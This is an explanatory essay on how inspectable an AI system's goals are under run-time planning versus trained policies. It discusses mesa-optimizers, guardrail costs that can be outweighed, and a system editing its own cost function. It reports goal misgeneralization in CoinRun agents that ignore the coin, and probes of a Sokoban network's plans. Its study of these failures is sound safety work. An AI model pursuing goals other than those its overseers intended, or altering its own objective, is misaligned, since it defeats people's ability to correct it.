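# Planning at Run Time versus Trained Policies: Which Makes an AI System's Goals Easier to Inspect

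## Two ways for an AI system to choose an action

An AI system that steers a robot arm, plays a board game or runs commands on a computer has to choose actions based on a description of its situation. Some systems do this by predicting, when they are about to act, where each possible action would lead, and taking the one whose predicted result scores best. Others use a neural network, trained beforehand, that maps a situation directly to an action. Such a network isn't designed to compare alternatives before acting, though it may do so anyway.

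The choice of design matters to people who want to check what a system is pursuing and correct it if necessary. A system that searches needs a rule for scoring outcomes, which somebody may be able to read, while a trained network contains no such rule as a separate part. Calling searching systems transparent and trained ones opaque may be roughly right in simple cases, but it ignores the differences between the things a person might want to read, and it assumes that the readable part determines what the system does.

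### Planners

A planner is a system that, at the moment of acting, searches over possible actions and picks those with the lowest predicted cost. In symbols:

`a* = argmin_a C(M(s, a))`

Here `s` is the situation and `a` is an action or, more often, a sequence of actions. The world model, `M`, is the part of the system that predicts what will follow from an action. The cost function, `C`, scores predicted outcomes, with lower scores being better. "Argmin over a" means "the `a` that makes the following quantity smallest", and `a*` is the action or sequence selected this way. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, usually talk of maximizing reward instead. The two are equivalent because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

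A world model can be a physics simulator, the rules of chess, or a network that learned its predictions from data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the learned kind as a probability distribution, `p(s', o', r | s, a)`, which gives the probability of each next state, observation and reward given the present state and an action. When the sensors show only part of the environment, the model must first infer a latent state (a list of numbers that encodes the situation) from the history of observations and actions. Because a learned model under this definition predicts reward as well as events, a system can fit the planner's formula exactly even when its `C` is output by a network rather than written by a person.

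Most planners look several steps ahead. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) describes the problem as choosing actions over a horizon of H steps to minimize the summed cost, with a world model predicting each state from the one before. In a perfectly predictable world, a system could compute the whole sequence once and carry it out without observing the results, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an open-loop plan. Real predictions go wrong, so engineers commonly have the system carry out the first step or two, observe the new state, and plan again. Because the horizon is finite, designers can also add a critic, a learned estimate of the future cost beyond it.

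### Trained policies, and where "amortized" comes from

A trained policy is a network that maps a situation directly to an action, training having already done the work of finding good ones:

`a = π(s)`

Neither `M` nor `C` appears in this formula, though both may have been used during training. Training adjusts the network's parameters over many situations, either by giving it good actions to copy or by shifting it towards actions that score well on average. Once training ends, the network runs without the score. Amos defines a fully amortized model as one that maps the situation to a solution and "does NOT access the objective".

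Researchers in probabilistic reasoning borrowed the word "amortize", which means to spread out a cost, and applied it to computation. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do computation up front so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people do something similar. They used the example of a picture of a dalmatian that most viewers find extremely hard to make out the first time but recognize instantly afterward. Most standard inference algorithms have no such memory, so they repeat the same work when they get the same question again. For action, amortization means doing the optimization once, in training, so that each later decision takes little computation.

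The savings can be very large. In an example from Amos, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems that a conventional solver needs 8 seconds to solve equally well. For control, *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) timed a learned controller against the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure that tries many candidate plans in the world model and concentrates on the better ones over successive rounds. The search used 45,000 predicted transitions per plan, while the learned controller used 20. The gap in elapsed time was smaller. The learned controller was between 3 and 49 times faster, depending on the task and how often the system replanned, and a search with a tighter budget would presumably have narrowed the gap further. Gaps like these explain why designers keep moving work from run time into training,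 regardless of the effect on legibility.

LePlanner also shows that a system can combine the two designs. It drafts a plan, then revises it three times, each time using a fixed world model to predict how far the plan would end up from the goal. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it still uses the objective while it runs. The goal can be read in such a system, but a learned network determines how to act on it, whereas a planner would apply an argmin.

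### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, brought the terms "direct" and "amortized" optimization into arguments about AI safety. Direct optimization computes each response when it is needed. The classic example is tree search in a board game, where the program builds a new tree of possible moves for every decision. Amortized optimization learns a function from past situations and their solutions, then applies it to new situations. According to Millidge, the two would differ even with unlimited computing power, because the direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized optimizer would find the best estimate of what solutions look like, given its data.

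Reward plays a different part in each. A planner consults its reward or cost every time it acts. A policy that came out of ordinary reinforcement learning met reward only as a source of updates to its parameters, and at run time it repeats and extends whatever those updates left behind. (Millidge also judges trained policies likely to be the safer kind, which is a separate claim.)

The distinction partly overlaps with an older one between model-based reinforcement learning, which uses a model of the environment, and model-free reinforcement learning, which does not. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classifies algorithms by whether they optimize afresh for each situation or learn a general mapping, and by whether they produce whole plans or single-step policies. Model-based planning generally optimizes a new plan for each situation,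 while model-free methods generally learn a policy. But some control methods compute a new policy for each state, and the category for learned mappings to whole plans was empty in 2020. LePlanner arguably now comes close to fitting that category.

Dreamer, a well-known family of agents, shows how the older labels mislead. It is called model-based because it has a world model, but it uses that model to train a policy and doesn't plan with it when acting, as *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) explains. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses the same kind of world model both to plan in the game Flappy Bird and to train a policy on imagined rounds of Atari Boxing. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the first use decision-time planning and the second background planning. An inspector therefore learns little from the fact that a system has a world model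 until they know when the system uses it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines decision-time planning without the usual requirement of an explicit world model. Under that definition, a network could plan at run time even if its designers built no planning components into it.

### Optimizers that nobody installed

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the terms for this possibility. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition concerns internal structure, not outward results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the optimizing. A planner meets the definition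 by construction, while a trained policy may or may not. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, an agent whose designers built tree search into the network, and suggest that a sufficiently expressive network without the built-in search could learn a similar algorithm.

A trained network of that sort is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the learned search sits one level below the training process that produced it.) The base objective is the criterion used in training, such as expected reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its search, which nobody wrote and which may differ from the base objective. Training pushes the network to score well in the situations it contains, but the two objectives can still be quite different in other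 situations. In those off-distribution situations, a mesa-optimizer follows its mesa-objective, because the base objective no longer affects its output after training. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution, only as an analogy. It selected human brains for spreading genes, yet people sometimes decide not to have children.

Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A programmer who writes down the wrong reward has an outer alignment problem. If the reward is right but training produces a network that searches for something else, the problem is one of inner alignment.

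In 2019, researchers did not know how often training produces mesa-optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions for it very poorly understood. They also assumed, but did not claim to have shown, that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. Millidge doubted that powerful mesa-optimizers would fit easily inside a single pass through a network, because search needs repetition and a pass has a fixed length. He thought one might form across many passes, as when a language model's output becomes input for its later steps.

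### A maze with a blue door

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with a maze. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Then it enters a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

Suppose the blue door is three steps to the left and a red box is two steps to the right. The planner's written cost for a plan is the number of steps, plus 10 if the plan doesn't end at a door. The last column gives the costs when "at a door" is replaced with "at something red".

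| Plan | Steps | Ends at | Cost as written | Cost with "red" in place of "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 3 | blue door | 3 | 13 |
| Go right | 2 | red box | 12 | 2 |
| Stand still | 0 | neither | 10 | 10 |

The planner goes left. Anyone can redo the sum and find a consequence the programmer may not have intended. Standing still has a cost of 10, so the planner would stand still rather than walk to a door eleven steps away. All of this assumes that the system recognizes a blue door as a door. If the planner had learned its cost from the red-door mazes, the ambiguity could reappear in `C`.

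The trained policy is harder to predict. In its training mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward on every run, and so lead to the same adjustments to the network's parameters. Even a complete training record therefore can't show which of the two the network learned. The network may have learned neither goal, and may simply follow habits of turning that happened to work. Watching it in the blue-door maze would help, and if it walks to the red box, that is fairly clear evidence that it follows color. But someone had to think of color to design that test. Doors in the training mazes may also have shared a shape, a size or a usual position, and each of those needs its own test.

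### What an inspector may want to read

Someone who inspects either system in the maze could be after any of these:

1. The goal. The planner has a line of code that mentions doors and steps. The policy has no such line, and the reward that trained it shows what the programmers selected for, which may not be what they got.
2. The predicted consequences. The planner's world model outputs a forecast, "three steps left ends at a door", that a person can check against the maze. The policy outputs an action. It may compute something like a forecast on the way, but nobody has labeled where.
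3. The options rejected. The planner scored the red box at 12 and standing still at 10. A policy may give each action a probability, but a 5% chance of going right doesn't tell anyone what the system expected to find there.
4. Whether the readable item really determines the action. A goal, forecast or list of alternatives is of little use to an inspector if the system would have acted the same way without it.

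One can check the last of these by changing the item and seeing whether the action changes. In the planner, replacing "door" with "red" makes right the lowest-scoring option, at 2, and the planner turns around. Rewriting the policy's reward after training has no effect, because the running network doesn't use it. This check measures what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason or plan actually produced the action.

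A system can have a legible goal and plan and still do badly on this count. Bansal and colleagues describe a failure they call "horizon-reset procrastination", which affects controllers that are trained to reach the goal at the end of their planning horizon but in use carry out only the first part of each plan before planning again. Each new plan resets the deadline, so in many cases the controller keeps approaching the goal and putting off its arrival. An inspector reading the log could find that every plan ends at the goal. The cross-entropy search in the same study was also sensitive to how often it replanned, though not necessarily for the same reason. On a task that required pushing an object into place, it succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block of actions and 90% when it carried out five blocks before replanning. Neither `C` nor `M` includes the number of blocks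 to carry out before replanning.

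## What a run-time planner lets an inspector read and change

The maze planner's cost function fitted on one line, and its predictions were easy to check against the maze. A kitchen robot would need a longer cost function and a trained world model. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes how the parts of such a planner might fit together. It is a position paper, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, expected that getting the whole design to work would probably take many years. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build systems that choose actions by predicting their results, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

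He also claims that such systems would be controllable and safe by design. How far this is true depends on what each part does and who or what can change it.

### One decision in LeCun's design

Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan to a table, and a person is standing close to the direct route. In the planning mode of LeCun's design, which he calls Mode-2, the robot would go through these steps:

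1. Perceive. An encoder network turns the camera images into a latent state, `s[0]`.
2. Propose. The actor, the module that looks for good actions, drafts a sequence `a[0], ..., a[T]`, such as four steps straight ahead.
3. Predict. The world model computes the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to compute the next one, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. Score. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, `F = Σ C(s[t])`.
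5. Revise. The actor changes the sequence to lower `F`, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap sequence.
6. Act. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and begins again with new images.

Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control and have used models that predict the next state since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns the world model and part of the cost. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how much a small change in any action would raise or lower the total cost. The actor can then adjust the whole sequence of actions to lower that cost. This works badly when the cost changes abruptly, and LeCun suggests other kinds of search for those cases.

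The cost has two groups of terms:

`C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s)`

The `IC` terms make up the intrinsic cost, which designers write. For a robot, they might cover dangerous heat, excessive force or a low battery. The `TC` terms are the critic's estimates of later intrinsic cost. The weights `u` and `v` determine how much each term counts at the moment, and a module called the configurator sets them to suit the task.

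| Part | Job | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and world model | Describe the present state and predict later ones | Learned |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores states by terms that designers wrote | Fixed |
| Critic | Estimates intrinsic cost beyond the plan | Learned from stored states and their costs |
| Actor | Searches for a cheap sequence of actions | A search procedure, plus learned policies for quick reactions |
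| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for a task, including the weights | LeCun leaves open how it would learn to split a task into subgoals |

The intrinsic cost is the easiest part to read. But an inspector who reads only the list of terms could miss that the configurator has given "keep away from people" a weight of zero, so the log has to include the weights for every decision. LeCun thought the configurator should only change the intrinsic cost's weights, because freer adjustments could make the robot's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. But a weight of zero still switches a term off, so designers would presumably also have to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights.

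The forecast is harder to read than the maze planner's "three steps left ends at a door". In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a world model should predict an abstract representation that leaves out whatever can't be predicted, and that search should happen in that representation too. The prediction for step three is therefore a list of numbers. Researchers can train a separate decoder to turn such numbers back into images, as LeCun showed for a video model in a 2024 lecture. That would help an inspector, but the decoder is another learned network and may add details that the planner's forecast lacks.

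Long plans are also hard to read if they consist of thousands of motor commands. LeCun proposes planning at several levels. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level of the plan is to get to the airport, the next is to go down to the street and take a taxi, and lower levels specify the movements. An inspector could read the top level as an outline and check the lower levels where something looked odd. In 2022, however, LeCun called hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem.

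### Nine thousand candidates behind one plan

The cross-entropy method from the last section is a simple search that needs no gradients. It starts with a rough guess about good actions, given as an average and a spread for each number in the action sequence. The program then samples many sequences from that guess, runs each through the world model, keeps the few that score best, and recalculates the average and spread from those. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.

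For example, suppose a cart needs a push of strength 7, and the planner scores each possible push by its distance from 7. In the first round it samples −6, −2, 1, 3, 5 and 8. The two closest are 5 and 8, so the new average is 6.5 and the new spread is 1.5. In the second round it samples around 6.5 and gets 4.5, 5.5, 6.2, 6.8, 7.4 and 9. Keeping the two closest, 6.8 and 7.4, moves the average to 7.1 and shrinks the spread to 0.3. The planner has nearly found the answer in two rounds without a formula for it.

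Real settings are much larger. One released planner samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, so 9,000 candidates stand behind a single plan.

An inspector can learn from a log of those candidates without reading it line by line. They can sort it by cost to see how close the other plans came to the chosen one. They can count the candidates that would have taken the pan close to the person, and check whether those were rejected because of the guardrail or for another reason. If the log includes the predicted states, they can also apply a different cost function to all 9,000 candidates without running the world model again.

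But the 9,000 candidates vary mainly in the early rounds. By the last rounds, most are small variations on one plan. Rescoring the log under a new cost function may also miss the best plan, because the search concentrated on plans that scored well under the old one. And if no candidate goes through the hallway, the inspector can't tell whether that route would have scored badly or the search never tried it.

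If half of the best-scoring sequences pass a post on the left and half on the right, their average heads straight for the post. Later rounds will usually correct this, because hitting the post scores badly, but the side the robot ends up on may depend on chance in the sampling. In that case there is no further reason why it went left, and an inspector can see this in the log. A gradient search instead records successive revisions of one plan, so an inspector can see how each change improved the score but will find few real alternatives.

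### Why this plan and not that one

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists questions that a user might ask a planning system, such as why it chose an action, why it didn't choose the one the user would have chosen, why its plan is cheaper or safer than the user's, or why it can't do what the user suggests. One way to handle the user's alternative is to insert it into the plan, let the planner complete the rest, and compare the result with the original plan.

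In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for answering questions about plans. In their user study, people's questions were usually contrastive, of the form "why A rather than B?" The method turns each question into a restriction on the planning problem, such as "the plan must go through the hallway", and solves the restricted problem. The user can then compare the new plan with the original and ask another question.

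For the robot with the pan, suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and each step within a meter of the person adds 5. Walking straight across takes four steps, one of them close to the person, for a total of 9. A detour around the counter takes seven steps, none of them close to the person, for a total of 7. A user who wonders why the robot didn't go straight across can see that the detour added 3 for extra steps but avoided the 5 for passing close to the person. Because each total is a sum, the user can compare any two plans term by term this way.

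Now the user insists on the hallway, and the restricted search finds a route that costs 11, all of it from steps. The robot avoided the hallway only because it was longer. If the restricted search had found a route that costs 6, the error would have been in the original search, which missed that route. If the hallway route had cost 40 because the world model predicted a collision with a door that is in fact open, the error would have been in the prediction. Contrastive questions can therefore help a person work out whether to correct the search, the cost or the world model, which is hard to tell from a list of 9,000 scores by itself.

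These answers are also faithful in the sense used earlier. They come from running the same `C` and `M` that chose the action, so they can't misstate the real cause the way an explanation written afterward can.

The question is hard to state for LeCun's design. Much of this research concerns planners whose models contain named facts, such as "the robot is in the hallway", but LeCun's latent state has no variable with that name. Someone would first have to train a classifier to recognize hallway states, and the explanation would be only as good as the classifier.

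### Safe "by design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun (2024) set out the safety claim most fully in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, where he said the system would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." In his proposal, a task objective measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are immutable terms meant to ensure safety, and the planner applies them to every predicted state, not just the last one.

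With large language models, by contrast, developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of good answers or on people's ratings. LeCun told Manyika that such training can cover common questions but always leaves out many rarer ones. He was talking mainly about getting answers right, but the argument also applies to safety, because training can't cover every dangerous situation, whereas a planner applies its guardrail costs to every plan it considers. The task objective is also separate from the guardrails, so a person can give the system a new task without any training and without changing the guardrails. This is a serious advantage if the costs and predictions are good.

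The Harvard lecture also included a broader argument that language models can't be made controllable without a major redesign. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability `e` of making the answer incorrect, an answer of `n` tokens stays correct with probability `(1 − e)^n`. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one. A model that corrects its mistakes breaks the second assumption, so this argument is much weaker than the one about guardrails.

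LeCun most recently made the claim on October 12, 2026, at an event in Seoul. According to a Chinese report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model completely, and that future objective-driven systems should be able to evaluate safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this isn't technically simple but considered it an engineering problem. According to a Korean report of the same event, 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning works most of the time, though that is a milder view than the one in the Harvard lecture. A guardrail on outcomes needs predictions of the consequences of actions, and Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world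 model*, reports LeCun's complaint that language models don't make these predictions reliably.

### What the guardrails guarantee

Some of the claim follows from the architecture. The planner takes the first action of the lowest-cost plan it has found, according to the cost function it has been given. If the search procedure is hand-written rather than learned, the planner has no other source of preferences. Whether a learned part could add preferences of its own is a separate question. LeCun points out that most interesting search problems are intractable, so the plan the planner finds will often not be the best one.

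A plan can still violate the guardrails, because in the 2022 equation they are terms in a weighted sum, and a planner can trade one term against another. In the pan example, staying put adds 12 to the sum because the pan never reaches the table, while the guardrail penalty applies to each step within a meter of the person.

| Plan | Steps | Steps near the person | Cost with penalty 2 | Cost with penalty 5 | Cost with penalty 20 |
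|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a penalty of 2, the robot carries the hot pan past the person to save three steps. With a penalty of 5, it takes the detour, but if a chair blocks the detour, it goes past the person because that scores 9 and waiting scores 12. Only the penalty of 20 makes it wait when the detour is blocked. The guardrail is part of every plan's score in all three columns, but how much protection it gives depends on the penalty someone chose.

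Uncertainty weakens the protection further. LeCun's design allows the world model to make several predictions, and the planner can then minimize either the average cost or the worst-case cost. Suppose the direct route is clear, but there is a 10% chance that the person will step towards it. With the penalty at 20, the average cost of going straight across is 4 + 2 = 6, which is lower than the cost of the detour, so the robot goes straight. The worst-case cost is 24, so a robot that minimizes that goes around. An inspector who reads the guardrail and its weight also needs to know which cost the planner uses.

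Designers could write a guardrail as a hard limit instead, and have the planner discard any sequence whose forecast breaks it. The LeCun lecture suggests this approach when it describes systems that "must satisfy objectives". Checking one plan against a hard limit is also much easier than finding the best plan, so the check can work even when the search is poor. But the system needs a safe fallback for when no plan passes, and standing still isn't always safe.

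Both kinds of guardrail apply only to plans. LeCun's design also has a Mode-1, in which a trained policy sends actions straight to the motors without using the world model or the cost. The system would use this mode for quick reactions and for skills it has copied from its own earlier planning. If a robot brakes or catches a falling cup in this mode, the guardrails don't score the action unless engineers add a separate check.

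The architecture also doesn't ensure that the cost function is right or the predictions are accurate. A guardrail against burning people won't prevent steam burns if its author forgot about steam, and it can fail if the world model wrongly predicts that the person will move aside. LeCun's lecture lists learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. He says people will solve the alignment problem by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and he compares designing objectives to making laws. That comparison suggests a long process of finding and closing loopholes, which is hard to reconcile with his phrase "safe by construction".

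### Changing the goal without retraining

Being able to change the goal is probably more useful than being able to read it, since it lets people fix a bad objective once they notice it. In the maze, replacing "door" with "red" turned the planner around at once. In LeCun's design, the same is true of outcomes within the planning horizon. An operator who wants the pan on the stove instead of the table changes the target, and the planner's next search is for a way to get it there.

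Beyond its horizon, the planner relies on the critic, so a change to the intrinsic cost takes effect more slowly there. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for a past state with the intrinsic cost that the system recorded later. If engineers rewrite the intrinsic cost, the critic keeps estimating the old one. A robot that plans five steps ahead could then obey the new rule for those five steps while heading for a place that only the old rule made attractive. The memory stores states as well as their costs, so engineers could rescore the old states under the new rule and retrain the critic on the results. That may not be enough, because the robot collected those states while pursuing the old goal, and they may include few of the situations that the new goal leads to.

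The world model can also limit which goals are available. If the model learned to discard the color of the pans because color never helped with prediction, engineers can't specify the red pan as a goal, since the latent state doesn't record color. They would have to retrain the encoder, because changing the cost function can't restore the missing information.

LeCun also wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent a drift towards bad behavior. Protecting it from the system's own learning makes sense, because a robot could otherwise lower its cost by changing how the cost is calculated instead of by behaving better. But blocking every outside change would also stop people from fixing a guardrail they had written badly. A workable version would have to let authorized people edit the terms while preventing edits by the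 system itself or by anyone who breaks into it. The 2022 paper doesn't describe such an arrangement, and the cost function alone can't provide it, because access depends on who controls the computer that runs the planner.

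## What a trained policy hides and what researchers have recovered from it

An operator can redirect LeCun's robot by changing the target in its cost function. A trained policy has no such target and doesn't use its reward to choose actions, so its designers may not discover that it learned the wrong goal until it enters an unfamiliar situation.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few routes. But in the training levels, the coin was always at the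 far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent stops doing anything sensible. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can get much further towards a bad outcome.

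The reward was correct, but as with the red doors in the maze, both goals earned the same reward in every training level. Running right was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

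Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one with the blue door. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned color rather than shape. The reward did not determine this, and an agent with a different architecture might have gone to the line.

In another of their games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, a goal that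 a person listing what the agent might have learned would probably not have thought of.

### Reading the goal from the critic

CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic rates how good a situation is with a single number, so it seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared this number for images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. It was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An inspector who ran this comparison before deployment could have discovered that something was wrong.

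They would still have got the goal wrong, because the critic gave its highest values to positions against the end wall, which suggests that the agent was trying to reach the wall. To check, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to give high values to positions near the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

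Inspection may also fail to find the intended goal because the network doesn't represent it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether CoinRun agents could avoid mistakes by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved results, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had gone wrong. Further analysis suggested that this internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, engineers can't correct the agent by strengthening its representation of the coin.

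Another approach is to infer the goal from behavior alone. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world by comparing two explanations for an agent's path: it was pursuing some goal, or it was following an arbitrary rule. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 to one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal, but the candidates here were just the accessible squares. In a larger environment it is hard to say which goals to consider, and the researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

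### What more varied training can fix

The CoinRun failure was easy to reduce once people knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed it randomly within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could handle coins anywhere. But these numbers don't carry over to other tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, they gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

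*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a different training objective would help. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in a hundred. An agent that always runs right still gets full reward in the other 99, so its average is within 1% of the best possible, and training for average reward can easily stop at this policy. Regret is the difference between the most that any policy could earn in a level and what this policy earns. If the agent misses the coin in the level where it is out of place, its regret there equals the coin's whole value. Training that minimizes the worst regret therefore rules out this policy, however rare such levels are.

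The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to maximizing average reward, but not when it comes close to minimizing the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the usual practice of randomizing the levels, though they didn't always find the policies the theory requires. These methods can only use levels that the level generator can produce, so if every coin it produces is yellow, they can't show whether the agent is pursuing coins or yellow things.

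More varied training changes the goal a policy is likely to learn, but it doesn't reveal that goal. The CoinRun results also don't show that the network performed any search, since an agent can run right out of habit. Langosco and colleagues point out that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Evidence that a trained policy can plan came from a different game.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

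In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that plays the game very well. DRC is a trained policy, and its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. The best-known version has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move.

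DRC solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. Planning would explain this, but learned rules of thumb might too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for evidence of planning.

They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. For each square of the board, each layer of DRC keeps a list of 32 numbers, `g`. The probe has a list of weights, `w_k`, for each possible answer `k`, and it picks the answer with the highest score:

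`score_k = w_k · g`

One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square. Each probe answered up, down, left, right or never, and the researchers took the correct answers from the agent's later moves. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could hardly work out a Sokoban solution by itself. Probes that received the raw board instead of the network's activations did far worse, which suggests that the network had computed the information.

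When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes were missing an arrow, but together the arrows amounted to a plan for solving the level.

The routes developed over several ticks, often several at once, with some growing forward from a box and others backward from a target. A procedure like this is called parallel bidirectional search, and it can be more efficient than searching only forward. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious but unworkable route and then replaced it with a longer one, or it switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the arrows matched its later moves better as the ticks went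 by.

None of this shows that the plan affects what the agent does. To test that, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the activations, adding the weights for "never" on squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long route began:

`g' = g + w_k`

The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used the same kind of edit with weights from randomly initialized probes.

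| Layer edited | Agent takes its long route | Same edit, random weights | Box takes its long route | Same edit, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely from one set of weights to the next. The trained weights still did much better at every layer. In the examples the researchers drew, the whole plan changed after the edit, so the edit apparently did more than nudge the agent one step at a time.

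Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra thinking time. The researchers also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but it is still an open question whether any ordinary agent would learn to plan in any environment.

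This would help an inspector a lot, because the probes recover the network's forecast of where the boxes will go, and the edits show that the forecast determines the action. But the probes don't reveal the goal, since they don't show what makes one route better than another.

### Looking for the score behind the plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for that missing part in a DRC network they had trained. They distinguished having a plan (a sequence of future actions) from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value.

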